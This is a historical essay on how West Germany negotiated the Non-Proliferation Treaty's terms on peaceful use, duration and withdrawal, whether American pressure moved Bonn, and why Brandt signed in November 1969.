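Bonn also sent the committee's members two memoranda. The first, of 7 April 1967, asked for unrestricted civilian use, a narrower technological gap between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and disarmament by the nuclear powers. The wording was so general that nobody could attack Bonn without also attacking other non-nuclear states. The second, of 6 March 1968, proposed changes in six areas, including regular reviews and more "adaptability" in the procedural clauses, which the press took to mean how long the treaty would last. It reached the delegations on 8 March, a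 week before the committee had to report to the United Nations. The United States and Britain refused to formally submit it, and Italy showed no interest in doing so. Bonn could circulate both texts at the United Nations only after Poland had distributed an attack on West Germany there.

### A right to nuclear energy, and a duty to share it

At first Bonn asked for nothing on civilian energy, and its comment of 4 January 1967 on the new draft dealt only with security. On 18 January Foster assured Knappstein that the treaty would leave non-nuclear states free to take full part in peaceful use. In a secret paper two days later, the Foreign Office went further and sought compensation for the technological lag that states would accept by giving up military programmes. Brandt made the demand public in the Bundestag on 1 February. He wanted the treaty to widen the civilian opportunities of non-nuclear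 states and to let them share what the nuclear powers had learned from weapons work. Schnippenkötter's working group in Bonn adopted an English motto, "not to impede, but even to foster".

Kuentzel concludes that Article IV began in Bonn that January. The dates support him on the duty to promote nuclear energy but not on the freedom to use it, which Foster had conceded before Bonn made an issue of it.

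The promise gained weight in stages:

- In February 1967 Washington offered to put it in a separate interpretation.
- After the April talks, the Americans added a paragraph protecting peaceful use to their draft article on inspections.
- In August 1967 the superpowers' first joint draft made it an article of its own.
- In January 1968 they strengthened the right to peaceful use.
- In May 1968 they turned the right to take part in nuclear exchange into an undertaking by all parties to "facilitate" it.

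Kuentzel, following an earlier study, credits Brandt and Stoltenberg with much of this progress. But Mexico, which had a seat in Geneva, proposed in September 1967 that the superpowers turn several of their promises into binding articles. The final wording of Article IV also drew on Italian and Nigerian proposals.

One change went against Bonn and stayed in the text. In the American draft of April 1967, civilian use had to be "in conformity with this treaty". By June it had to conform to Articles I and II, which banned spreading and acquiring weapons. Brandt pointed out to NATO's foreign ministers that the new wording was less favourable, presumably because other governments could then ask whether a civilian project amounted to making a bomb.

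Much then depended on where "manufacture" began. Foster told the US Senate that the treaty would forbid a prototype, or parts useful only in a nuclear explosive. It would allow reactors that ran on plutonium and, under inspection, uranium enrichment and the stockpiling of fissile material for a peaceful programme. These permissions mattered more to West Germany, with its ambitions in reactors and fuel, than any promise of help.

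Washington read the promise of the "fullest possible" exchange as covering only cooperation that US law allowed, so it could still refuse individual exports and keep enrichment technology secret. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, went further in a speech, telling other governments that the treaty would not require any signatory to accept technological dependence. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, later complained that the speech had promised more than was realistic and that nobody had consulted his commission. Bonn quoted Goldberg's words in the note it issued on signing the treaty.

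Kuentzel regards Article IV as the treaty's central contradiction, because it encourages the spread of technology that can also produce material for bombs. He contrasts it with a plan that the British writer Leonard Beaton published in 1966, under which only multinational plants would have enriched uranium or separated plutonium. His criticism is sound, but Beaton's plan had little chance politically. Japan, Italy and Brazil wanted as much freedom as West Germany did, and a treaty without such states would have done little to stop the spread of weapons.

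### Peaceful explosions

In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release gas or oil. Article II bans explosives for such projects as well as bombs, so non-nuclear states asked what they would get in return.

Japan raised the issue of peaceful nuclear explosions before Bonn did, telling Washington late in 1966 that it would support a treaty that allowed them. Brazil wanted to keep the right to carry them out itself. Grewe and Brandt warned in January and February 1967 that a ban could hold back civilian industry. The superpowers first put a promise to share the benefits into the preamble. Mexico and others wanted it in an article, and in January 1968 it became one. Under Article V, nuclear powers are to make the benefits available to non-nuclear parties without discrimination and at the lowest possible price.

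An anonymous West German official claimed that German negotiators had contributed heavily to the treaty's wording on peaceful nuclear explosions. This may well be true, but the claim is second-hand and comes from an interested party, and Japan and Brazil had stronger reasons to care. In July 1968 Brandt was still saying that such explosions might be useful within a few years, even in a densely populated country. A 1972 study for the economics ministry found them impracticable in West Germany for the foreseeable future. A few years later, German firms agreed to study an Egyptian plan, never carried out, to blast a canal to the Qattara Depression for a hydroelectric plant.

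When Bonn signed the NPT, it declared that the treaty must not hinder progress in developing and applying the technology of peaceful nuclear explosions. Kuentzel thinks the declaration largely undermined Article II's ban on nuclear explosive devices. It showed that Bonn wanted to continue its research, but a unilateral statement could not permit a device that the treaty forbids, and Bonn did not try to build one.

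### How long, and how to leave

The superpowers wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bonn wanted it to last five or ten years. Brandt raised the idea with Rusk on 26 April 1967, and in October he reportedly suggested five years. Any state could withdraw in an emergency, but because of Germany's history, a German government that did so would look as if it were about to build a bomb. If the treaty expired on a fixed date, Bonn could decline to renew it without having to accuse anyone or explain itself.

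In 1965 Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had proposed that non-nuclear states renounce nuclear weapons by declaration for a limited period. In October 1967 Rome proposed an amendment it had worked out with Bonn. Under it, the treaty would run for a set number of years and then renew automatically, except for governments that had given notice six months before the end. Switzerland, which like West Germany was outside both the United Nations and the committee, also objected to an unlimited commitment. In November it suggested a definite period, followed by a conference to decide on renewal.

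The draft of January 1968 came closer to the Swiss idea than to the Italian one. The treaty would last for twenty-five years, after which a conference would extend it, either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, by a majority decision that bound all the parties. Kuentzel credits this clause chiefly to West Germany and also to Italy. That is fair for the pressure to limit the treaty's duration, but neither government got the mechanism it had asked for. The Italian amendment would have let a state leave at the end of each term, whereas under Article X a majority could keep it in, and even a fixed extension would postpone the treaty's end. Kiesinger complained to the cabinet's defence council that same month about both the length and the majority vote. In 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

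Both superpowers had planned to include a right of withdrawal, partly to reassure countries that could build nuclear weapons, so Bonn cannot take credit for it. A government that wants to leave must give three months' notice and tell the UN Security Council which extraordinary events led to its decision, but it alone judges those events and needs nobody's approval.

Bonn wanted the treaty to name in advance the events that would justify withdrawal. German politicians' proposals included the end of NATO, a superpower missile defence system, and threats from a nuclear state, and Brandt added interference with civilian nuclear energy. None of these entered the text, but in July 1968 Rusk acknowledged that some countries might regard the dissolution of NATO as such an event. On signing, Bonn declared that it would remain free to protect its highest interests under the UN Charter's right of self-defence.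 Kuentzel reads this as a claim to withdraw at once, but the statement does not go that far, and it could not have bound the other parties if it had.

Bonn did better on amendments. It wanted those adopted by majority to bind only the states that accepted them, as Article VIII provides.

The same article provides for a review conference five years after the treaty takes effect, and for others at five-year intervals if a majority of members asks for them. Bonn's second memorandum had asked for automatic reviews. The superpowers added the provision for later conferences to their draft of 11 March 1968, three days after the memorandum reached Geneva. The memorandum had little time to influence them, and Sweden had already proposed such conferences in February, so Bonn was supporting a change that others had obtained.

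| West German or Italian demand | Obtained | Not obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to research, produce and use nuclear energy | An "inalienable right" in Article IV | Removal of the link to Articles I and II |
| Help with civilian technology | A general duty to facilitate exchange | Guaranteed fuel supplies or access to weapons research |
| Peaceful explosions | Access to the benefits through the nuclear powers, Article V | Devices of one's own |
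| A short term, with each state free to leave at the end | Twenty-five years, then a conference, Article X | An individual choice at the end of the term |
| Named grounds for withdrawal | Each state judges its own emergency | Any list of events |
| Automatic reviews | One after five years, then others on request | Automatic repetition |
| Amendments that bind only states that accept them | Granted in Article VIII | Nothing |

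Bonn still did not sign after these gains. As Washington settled one set of German objections, Bonn raised another. After the civilian guarantees of February 1967, the dispute moved to inspections, then to the time limit, then to a clause on good conduct by nuclear states. In August 1967 Bonn asked for the right to leave if a nuclear power blackmailed it. Hepp, an adviser to Strauss, wrote in 1968 that the original aim had been to starve the treaty to death in a discussion of details. That was the CSU's aim, but Brandt was using the same discussion to get a treaty his coalition could accept. Washington must have found it hard to tell the two aims apart.

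### Enriching uranium at Almelo

The first practical test of the peaceful-use terms came on 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT entered into force. West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands signed a treaty at the Dutch town of Almelo to develop and run gas centrifuges together. These machines spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that reactors need, and the same process, taken further, yields material for bombs. The partners promised not to let their work help any non-nuclear state acquire nuclear weapons. The first joint plants were in the Netherlands and Britain, and one at Gronau in West Germany followed in the 1980s.

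Article IV gave the Almelo project legal cover, though the project did not depend on it. West German centrifuge research was older than the treaty, and the three governments were already discussing a joint project before Brandt decided to sign. Foster had told the Senate that the treaty allowed enrichment under inspection, so Moscow would have found it hard to call a German share in such a plant a breach. The project also offered a way to reduce West German dependence on American enriched uranium. The treaty's promises of exchange could not do this, because Washington still decided what it would supply.

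### The sale to Brazil

In June 1975, less than two months after depositing its ratification, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil two nuclear power plants together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Hilfrich (2014), in *Roots of Animosity*, which is based mainly on German archives, describes this as the first sale of a complete fuel cycle to a developing country. At twelve billion marks, it was also West Germany's largest export deal up to then. Brazil had first approached the American company Westinghouse, but Washington did not allow the company to export the sensitive technology.

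Bonn defended the sale to Brazil by pointing to Article IV, but this was a weak argument because Brazil had not signed the NPT and the duty to facilitate exchange applies between parties to the treaty. Its better argument was that a separate agreement with the IAEA put the German-supplied plants under inspection. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt even claimed that Brazil had accepted stricter duties than the treaty would have imposed. American critics replied that the inspections covered only what West German firms delivered, and that nothing would stop Brazil from using the know-how to build other plants for military purposes.

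The American attitude had changed since 1968 because India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 with help from a civilian programme that Canada and the United States had supported. In June 1975 the Washington Post called the sale "reckless". Fred Iklé, the director of the American arms control agency, suggested that Bonn delay until the main exporting countries had agreed on new rules. Peter Hermes, who had negotiated the agreement for the Foreign Office, feared losing the contract to an American company. That October Schmidt said publicly that Washington had never protested. Von Staden, by then ambassador to the United States, had to correct him.

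President Jimmy Carter pressed much harder from January 1977. His officials wanted a moratorium on reprocessing and on exporting the technology for it. Joseph Nye, who handled the subject at the State Department, told the Germans that the NPT was no longer enough to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. When they objected that a ban would discriminate against poorer countries, his colleague Warren Christopher answered that the United States would accept discrimination if it prevented a nuclear catastrophe. Schmidt showed Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, how many jobs the German nuclear industry would lose. Some officials in the West German Foreign Office shared the American objections.

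Bonn had the guarantee of civilian use and exports in writing by June 1968 but did not sign the NPT for another seventeen months, which weakens Hilfrich's claim that the guarantee was the major reason for signing. The guarantee certainly mattered to industry, but it was worth less in 1977 than Bonn had hoped. Article IV gave the Germans a legal argument that American officials could not dismiss, but it did not settle what obligations exporters had to buyers outside the treaty. Bonn kept the Brazilian contract and agreed not to make similar deals in future.

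## How hard did the United States press Bonn?

By June 1968 Bonn had won nearly all the treaty changes it was going to get, but it still would not sign. Washington had obvious leverage because West Germany relied on the American divisions stationed there. American leaders talked about withdrawing troops several times in the 1960s, but nearly always to get Bonn to pay for them. On the treaty they mostly offered explanations and reassurance, with occasional warnings, and early in 1969 President Nixon told his officials not to press Bonn at all.

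| Date | What Washington did | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| September 1962 | Kennedy told the British defence minister that the United States might have to "haul out" of Germany | No German weapons programme |
| January 1963 | Kennedy told his advisers to be ready to cut forces in Germany quickly | Relief for the American balance of payments |
| October 1963 | Rusk told von Hassel that keeping the troops in Germany depended on German payments | Payments in full |
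| Spring 1967 | The United States agreed with Bonn and London to withdraw 35,000 soldiers | Lower costs abroad and a new payments deal |
| February 1968 | Walt Rostow warned Barzel about refusing to sign and building a bomb | A German signature |
| July 1968 | Rusk warned Strauss about delay | A German signature |
| February 1969 | Nixon ordered that nobody press Bonn | A German signature before the September election |

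### Troops and money

American soldiers in West Germany exchanged their dollars for marks, and foreign governments could exchange the dollars they accumulated for gold. According to Lanoszka, the foreign-exchange cost of the troops rose from $345 million in 1956 to $749 million in 1962. The American gold stock shrank by almost a third between 1958 and 1962. Washington therefore asked Bonn for offset payments. For every dollar the United States spent in Germany on defending Europe, West Germany was supposed to buy a dollar's worth of American arms.

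Bonn resented the arrangement, which made American protection look conditional and tied German forces to American suppliers. In the first round of talks, in 1960 and 1961, the German side brought up nuclear weapons. Strauss, then defence minister, wanted more influence over the use of nuclear weapons on German soil before he would agree to such large purchases. The two governments reached an agreement in 1961, largely because the new Berlin Wall had persuaded Bonn to spend more on defence. In the next agreement Bonn promised payment only "subject to the availability of funds", and its defence ministry said it could not offer more than $1 billion.

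In January 1963 Kennedy, who was losing patience, told the National Security Council that Washington should be "prepared to reduce quickly, if we so decided, our military forces in Germany". The press found out that Washington was considering cuts, and Bonn protested. That October Rusk publicly promised that the six American divisions would stay as long as they were needed, but a day earlier he had privately told von Hassel that West Germany would have to meet its offset payments to keep them. Rusk was pressing Bonn with an explicit threat, but his demand was for money.

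Kennedy's remark about hauling out did concern nuclear weapons, but he made it to a British minister. The only nuclear commitment his administration extracted from Bonn was its signature on the 1963 test ban. Lanoszka points out that West Germany gave up little militarily by signing, since it had no weapons to test.

Trachtenberg believes that Washington went further that year and intervened in German politics to replace Adenauer with Erhard, after Adenauer had signed his treaty with de Gaulle. Lanoszka disagrees, noting that Adenauer had already promised after the 1961 election to step down so that the liberal FDP would join his coalition, and that Erhard was popular because he had managed the country's economic recovery. Lanoszka's explanation is simpler, though the change of chancellor suited the Americans.

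Erhard was more willing than Adenauer to make promises, but he did not keep them. When he visited Johnson in Texas in December 1963, he pledged to offset the full cost of American troops in West Germany. His cabinet then agreed to freeze defence spending in favour of public wages. McNamara told his German counterpart that he was "making no threats", but that the United States could not possibly accept the loss of gold without German help. Under the 1964 agreement Bonn owed $1.14 billion. In the first year it paid $267 million, with $687 million expected by December. Erhard cut taxes and expanded welfare programmes in 1965 and 1966, while German officials reminded the Americans of the hyperinflation of the 1920s.

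In September 1966 Erhard went to Washington again, and the visit went badly. His coalition collapsed the following month, a week into a new round of talks on payments. Some American officials had already concluded that linking troops to payments was counterproductive. It had brought in little money and helped weaken a chancellor who wanted closer relations with the United States, which benefited the Gaullists in his own party.

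Britain joined the new talks because it was struggling to defend the pound and might have had to bring its own soldiers home. The 1967 agreement allowed the United States to withdraw 35,000 military personnel and Britain 5,000. Bonn accepted additional offsets once Washington became more flexible about letting it buy American Treasury bonds. In remarks published by the Italian research institute IAI (1967), a speaker at a conference in Italy that May gave the British figure as 6,000. He thought the withdrawal "neither disastrous nor basically wrong", but cited the talks as an example of allies defending their national interests and being less willing to compromise.

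This news reached West Germans when the quarrel over the treaty was at its loudest. On 10 May 1967 Karl Theodor zu Guttenberg, a CSU politician, complained to Rusk about a plan to rotate two American brigades. According to the record in the National Security Archive, he called it "a withdrawal dressed up to look like a rotation". He said that many Germans saw it as a sign that Washington cared less about European security, particularly because it coincided with the treaty dispute. He did not mention any American demand that Bonn sign to keep the brigades.

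### Johnson's arguments and warnings

Johnson and Kiesinger discussed Kiesinger's worries about the treaty and American troop withdrawals when they met in April 1967, according to the summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between President Johnson and Chancellor Kiesinger* (1967). Johnson spoke about the high cost of keeping troops in Western Europe, was annoyed by criticism in the German press, and wanted a "different relationship with the Soviet Union". Kiesinger could easily have concluded that American protection would become less certain if he obstructed the treaty.

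But he had already decided not to reject the treaty outright. Earlier that month he told Hubert Humphrey, Johnson's vice president, that it was a "serious problem". He disagreed, though, with the West German conservatives who called it politically unacceptable, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *US Embassy Bonn Telegram 11806 to State Department* (1967).

American officials spent a great deal of time explaining the treaty. After Kiesinger publicly accused Washington of complicity with Moscow, the American arms control agency drew up a list of its dealings with Bonn, which is also in the National Security Archive. The list includes more than twenty contacts between 12 January and 22 February 1967 alone. The agency wanted to defend its record, so it had reason to count every dinner and telephone call, but the list still shows how much attention Bonn was getting. In another exchange,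 the German diplomat Georg von Lilienfeld presented eight requests that Bonn considered essential, including protection against nuclear blackmail and a limit on the treaty's duration. Eugene Rostow, an under secretary of state and Walt Rostow's brother, replied that Washington's first concern was the integrity of the alliance.

Walt Rostow spoke much more sharply to Barzel in February 1968, in the same talk in which he reassured him about NATO's nuclear arrangements. He said Germany had to depend on collective security. If it refused to sign and decided to defend itself with its own nuclear weapons, he said, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and enter a very difficult period in which "you might well be destroyed".

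Rostow's warning applied to a government that both refused to sign and built a bomb, and he did not say that the United States would withdraw its troops. But Barzel knew that the alliance consisted largely of American power, so he could have taken the remark as a threat.

In July 1968 Rusk met Strauss, and the administration warned that further delay would provoke a reaction from West Germany's allies as well as the East. Goroku notes that reassurance soon followed. In September the United States, Britain and France rejected the Soviet claim to a right of intervention in West Germany, and Rusk urged Gromyko to stop the diplomatic attacks that made it harder for Bonn to sign.

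Johnson might have pressed harder if the Senate had approved the treaty. He believed that American ratification would give him leverage to get Bonn to sign. But the Senate put off its vote after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and Johnson could hardly demand that the Germans hurry to join a treaty his own country had not ratified.

### Nixon's instruction

Nixon took the treaty to the National Security Council on 29 January 1969, nine days after his inauguration. A directive of 5 February recorded that the administration would resume ratification, would put no pressure on other countries, "particularly" West Germany, and would not extend American security commitments in return for signatures. Officials were to deny in public that they meant to press anyone, while sounding confident that other countries would join.

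Historians have often taken this directive as proof that Nixon cared little about the spread of nuclear weapons. He did doubt that treaties could stop it, and he and his adviser Henry Kissinger later called the Non-Proliferation Treaty "nuts". But Goroku argues that he wanted a German signature because Moscow's ratification depended on it. The administration feared that pressure would turn the treaty into an issue in the September election and delay a signature until afterwards. Nixon also thought that Kennedy and Johnson had damaged the alliance by neglecting European views. He had little else to offer Bonn, since members of Congress were calling for large troop cuts in Europe and he believed that any hint of wider guarantees would cost him the Senate's consent to the treaty.

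Moscow wanted Nixon to press Bonn to join the treaty. On 1 April Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, complained to William Rogers, Nixon's secretary of state, that American negotiators had promised that West Germany would join. He said the United States bore the main responsibility for getting it to do so. Nixon had told reporters in March that he had not pressed Bonn, officially or unofficially, and did not intend to.

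In July the administration reviewed the results and found that the treaty no longer caused quarrels between Washington and Bonn, but that West Germany was no closer to signing. Kiesinger had just postponed the decision. Another American document, which Lanoszka quotes, is more positive, saying that the absence of pressure had "substantially decreased emotional resistance in Germany". Both assessments may be right. Nixon's restraint did not produce the early signature he wanted, but it left Strauss without American threats to campaign against.

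### Did American threats stop a German bomb?

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American threats held Bonn back. In his theory, a weak state with dangerous neighbours can never be certain that its protector will stay, so it has reason to want its own nuclear weapons even under a strong guarantee. The protector therefore has to threaten to abandon it militarily if it keeps pursuing them, and promise continued or greater protection if it stops. The threat works when the weaker state depends heavily on the protector's forces, as West Germany did.

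Miller's largely admiring *Article Review 50* (2016) explains why this theory is attractive. By Gerzhoy's count, twelve of the twenty-seven states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Several of them hosted large numbers of American troops and warheads. If guarantees were enough, those states should have been the least interested in a bomb.

Gerzhoy's evidence on West Germany includes the nuclear projects of the 1950s and signs that Bonn's interest revived after Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force (MLF). He gives most weight to Rostow's warning to Barzel, after which he believes West German leaders faced "unsustainable pressure" to sign. He also attributes Kiesinger's shift from publicly attacking the treaty in 1967 to privately reassuring the Americans to "heavy US pressure".

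Lanoszka rejects most of this:

- Kiesinger, whom the warning was supposed to move, never signed the treaty.
- Rostow warned against building a bomb, but West German leaders had already decided not to build one.
- Barzel wrote a memorandum for Kiesinger about the conversation and left the warning out. He reported instead how he had presented Bonn's demands.
- Kiesinger's outspokenness in 1967 may have been a bargaining tactic, which he could drop as the text improved.

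The omission of the threat from Barzel's memorandum damages Gerzhoy's case most, because the threat could only have influenced Kiesinger if he had heard about it. Barzel could have told him in person, but Gerzhoy would need evidence that he did. Kiesinger's admission that the uproar had been useful also fits the idea that he was bargaining.

The political scientist Jonas Schneider challenged Gerzhoy's article in the journal that had published it, and Gerzhoy replied (Schneider and Gerzhoy 2016, *Correspondence*). Goroku says they disagreed over whether the Johnson administration coerced Bonn or reassured it. Rusk's talk with Strauss is part of the evidence for coercion. Goroku thinks the administration did both, which is probably right about its conduct in 1968, but that doesn't settle whether the coercion had any effect.

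According to Lanoszka, Schneider and the political scientist Makreeta Lahti both found that the Johnson administration decided against ruthless pressure in favour of "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion". Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a dissertation on American policy towards West Germany and Israel, explains why it had little choice. Washington had few ways to punish Bonn that would not also have harmed the United States, and it feared that harsh treatment would encourage nationalism or neutralism. Bonn had no realistic nuclear option of its own, because other powers would have reacted strongly to any attempt to build a bomb. Lahti believes that NATO made American protection credible enough to keep West Germany fairly satisfied without nuclear weapons. Israel, which had no formal American guarantee, did build them.

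Lanoszka also sees a contradiction in Gerzhoy's theory. If fear that the Americans would leave first drew Adenauer to nuclear weapons, a credible threat to leave should have made Bonn want them more. Gerzhoy answers that the protector has to combine its threat with assurance.

Miller asks how much assurance an ally needs. Gerzhoy's article mentions troops and consultation but doesn't specify how many troops or what kind of consultation would be enough, and its account of the MLF suggests that an offer of shared control over nuclear weapons also mattered. The lack of a threshold is a serious difficulty for a theory meant to guide policy. In 1967 the United States withdrew 35,000 soldiers after it had dropped the MLF, and West Germany still did not start a weapons programme. Either a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group and the remaining divisions were enough assurance, or Bonn did not want a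 bomb badly enough for the lost assurance to matter.

Miller also asks why an ally would start a weapons programme if it could expect its protector to stop it. He suggests that Washington gained a reputation for enforcing non-proliferation only in the 1970s. The question is less puzzling in the West German case, because de Gaulle, not Washington, ended the only project Bonn had joined.

### What refusal might have cost

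In August 1968, Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office about not signing the treaty. Its answers, which the Wilson Center summarises, are a good test of Gerzhoy's argument, because officials who thought Washington was threatening to abandon West Germany should have put that danger first.

Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, conceded that the alliance would face "a severe stress test" if the treaty failed for lack of a German signature, but he was confident that West Germany, as a member of the alliance, could get through it. Schnippenkötter thought that the damage would be "objectively low", though the general atmosphere would suffer more. He expected only "a certain annoyance" among Democrats in the United States, and he did not believe that Moscow would refuse to negotiate on strategic weapons because of Bonn.

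Both men opposed the treaty and had reason to play down the cost of refusing it. Helmut Allardt, the ambassador in Moscow, took a middle position. Governments could sign the treaty in Washington, London or Moscow. Allardt proposed signing in the first two, under certain conditions, and signing in Moscow only if Soviet behaviour improved. This would have satisfied the allies West Germany depended on and left it something to bargain with.

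The Foreign Office could not agree on how dangerous it would be to refuse the treaty. Otto Hauber, a specialist in Schnippenkötter's part of the ministry, prepared a fourth assessment in consultation with other officials. He reported that his political judgement differed from that of all three ambassadors and that he could not find a "common denominator". Hans Ruete, the senior official who had asked for the assessments, sent Brandt both Schnippenkötter's assessment and Hauber's.

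Brandt and Bahr had no such doubts. In mid-1968 Bahr asked in a memorandum whether the government could withstand "combined pressure from East and West" and act against its own allies. He thought that anyone realistic about West Germany's political weight would have to say no. He worried especially about straining relations with "our protector, the United States", and he expected the country to become more isolated as its other allies signed. Brandt warned that nobody would show solidarity with West Germany or defend it if it refused to sign.

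They wanted to sign, so they had as much reason to stress the danger as Grewe had to dismiss it. Kiesinger's remarks are better evidence, because he had no wish to sign. In 1966 he said that West Germany could not reject a non-proliferation treaty. That was more than a year before Rostow warned Barzel, so he can't have got the idea from that warning. Three years later he said that there was nothing one could do against a superpower and that the country would have to sign in the end. In private he called West Germany "a virtual protectorate of the USA".

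Lanoszka calls this kind of pressure "diffuse". West German leaders feared isolation because their country was exposed and dependent, so Washington did not have to threaten them. Diffuse pressure explains why Kiesinger never rejected the treaty, and why many politicians who disliked it bargained over its wording instead. Explicit threats explain much less. They got Bonn to promise offset payments, which it then largely failed to make, and there is no record of Washington telling Kiesinger to sign or lose American troops.

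Dependence on American protection could also make West Germans more reluctant to sign. The American embassy reported that a growing number of officials in the Foreign Office believed further Western troop withdrawals were inevitable. They therefore wanted safeguards against Soviet pressure before accepting a treaty that would last for decades.

Diffuse pressure also does not explain when West Germany signed the treaty. The country depended on American troops just as much in June 1969, when Kiesinger put off the decision, as in November, when Brandt's government signed.

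## Why did Brandt sign in November 1969?

Kiesinger, who was still chancellor in June 1969, wanted the Soviet Union to give up its claim to a right of intervention before he signed the treaty. Brandt, who had replaced him by November, signed first and took up the claim in separate talks.

### The Grand Coalition's deadlock

On 15 July 1968, two weeks after the treaty opened for signature, Brandt wrote to Kiesinger that the "credibility of our détente policy" (the easing of tension with the Soviet bloc) depended on joining it, and proposed signing by early autumn. Georg Ferdinand Duckwitz, the state secretary in the Foreign Office, had made much the same case in a memorandum nine days earlier.

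If Strauss had carried out his threat to end the joint parliamentary group of the CDU and CSU, Kiesinger would have lost more than a minister, because the CDU alone had fewer seats than the Social Democrats. The threat was believable. As the Wilson Center notes, Strauss did persuade the CSU deputies to end the partnership in late 1976, and they backed down only when the CDU threatened to compete with them in Bavaria.

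The quarrel became more open in January 1969, when Brandt, writing as party leader, published an article in favour of signing. The press reported that Duckwitz had forbidden the treaty's opponents in the Foreign Office to speak about it in public. Strauss was threatening to resign if the government signed, and Stoltenberg, the research minister, was also firmly opposed. Kiesinger could keep his cabinet united only by avoiding a decision, and in June he put the question off until after the autumn election.

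CDU and CSU supporters were less hostile to the treaty than the parties' politicians. Goroku cites a March 1969 poll in which 43 per cent of West Germans favoured the treaty and 29 per cent opposed it. Among CDU and CSU supporters, 40 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent opposed. The parties feared losing votes to the far right over the treaty. Only a minority of their supporters opposed it, though a minority could matter in a close election.

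### The enemy-state clauses

In January 1969 Kiesinger's government told Washington that the greatest obstacle to signing was a Soviet legal claim under the UN Charter, which the victors of the Second World War drew up in 1945. Article 2 forbids members to threaten or use force against other states, and Article 53 requires regional alliances to get the Security Council's authorization for enforcement action. But Article 53 exempts measures to prevent renewed aggression by an "enemy state", meaning any country that fought a signatory of the Charter during the war. Article 107 adds that the Charter does not rule out action that the responsible governments take against such a state as a result of the war.

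Moscow read the two articles as giving it a continuing right to intervene in West Germany by force. Duckwitz's 1969 telegram, *Duckwitz an Botschaft Washington*, lists the Soviet documents by date: a statement of 28 January 1967, an aide-mémoire and a note late that year, and another aide-mémoire on 5 July 1968. The first came as the quarrel over the draft treaty was beginning, and the last came four days after the treaty opened for signature.

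The treaty's opponents found it decisive that Bonn would be promising Moscow never to have nuclear weapons while Moscow still claimed the right to send its army into West Germany. Their argument gained force on the night of 20 August 1968, when the Soviet Union and four allies invaded Czechoslovakia. Even leading Social Democrats told American officials that West Germany could not join the treaty for the time being.

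The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 was weaker evidence about the UN Charter's enemy-state clauses than it seemed, because Czechoslovakia had never been an enemy state and Moscow had not needed Articles 53 and 107 to invade it. The invasion did show that Soviet leaders would use force in Central Europe if they thought their position there was in danger. Some Foreign Office officials recognized this difference and warned against using the enemy-state dispute as a reason to delay signing.

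In September the United States, Britain and France declared that neither the Soviet Union nor its allies had any such right, and that an armed attack on West Germany would bring an immediate response under the North Atlantic Treaty. Rusk repeated this at the United Nations on 2 October. Bonn also took its case to a conference of non-nuclear states in Geneva, where it could speak though not a UN member. On 27 September, at West Germany's initiative, the conference adopted a resolution that the UN Charter's ban on force was indivisible. Kiesinger's government thanked its allies for their statements but still did not sign the treaty. Once the US Senate had postponed its vote, opponents in Bonn could treat the treaty as a closed matter until Nixon took office.

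### What Moscow would concede

Late in January 1969, Bonn offered to sign the treaty if Moscow agreed to apply Article 2 of the UN Charter to West Germany without discrimination, even though the country was not a UN member. Bonn asked Washington to support the proposal and asked the NATO allies to jointly reject the Soviet claim.

The Soviet reply of 6 February gave Bonn part of what it wanted. Moscow promised that West Germany would have the same standing under the treaty as any other party, and accepted that UN Security Council Resolution 255 covered it. In that resolution, passed in June 1968, the council welcomed the promise of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to help any state that gave up nuclear weapons and came under nuclear attack or threat. But the reply did not mention Article 2. On 24 February Bonn sent back a text with the missing sentence on Article 2 added, and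 on 10 March Moscow gave the same answer as before.

The resolution's value to Bonn lay in equal treatment, since it offered little protection. When Brandt's government later put the treaty to parliament, it admitted in its explanatory memorandum, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), that the resolution gave West Germany no additional security. The Security Council would have to decide on any help, and the Soviet Union could veto it.

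The remaining issue was Article 2, on which Kiesinger would not compromise. At the end of February, he asked Nixon how the public could accept a signature while the Soviets claimed a right to intervene whenever it suited them. The joint NATO statement failed because Britain and France hesitated. Britain made its own statement in June, and Rogers, Nixon's secretary of state, promised Brandt that the United States would make one when West Germany signed.

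Moscow suspected that Bonn's demands were an excuse. Kuznetsov complained to Rogers in April that whenever the West German foreign minister spoke in favour of signing, the chancellor quickly pointed out that the minister had no authority to do so. The Soviet Union did not want to be deceived. This suspicion largely explains why Moscow treated the signature as a test. Bonn was offering better relations, but Soviet officials could not tell which part of the government was making the offer. A signature would bind the whole government, and it concerned the weapon Moscow most feared in German hands.

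### Brandt's change of order

Brandt wanted to settle relations with the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany, a policy known as Ostpolitik. He hoped for a treaty with Moscow renouncing force, easier dealings with East Germany and, eventually, membership of the United Nations. None of this was possible if the Soviet Union opposed it. Kieninger argues that Ostpolitik required West Germany both to give up nuclear weapons, which reassured the East, and to take part in NATO's nuclear arrangements, which protected it while it negotiated. Brandt had already argued in a letter of July 1968 that Ostpolitik required giving up nuclear weapons, fifteen months before he could act on it.

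On 22 September 1969, six days before the election, Brandt told Gromyko that the new government would sign the treaty and would not ask the Soviet Union to ratify first. He was still Kiesinger's foreign minister, in a cabinet that had postponed the decision, and he could not know who would be chancellor.

After the election of 28 September, the CDU and CSU remained the largest group in the Bundestag. But the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP together had a majority of twelve seats, and the FDP's leader, Walter Scheel, agreed to govern with Brandt. The new government would not include Strauss and Stoltenberg, and it would not need to keep the CSU content. On 13 October, eight days before the new cabinet took office, Bahr gave Kissinger a timetable for signing in Washington. He promised that the West German delegation would come to finish the subject and would not look for new problems.

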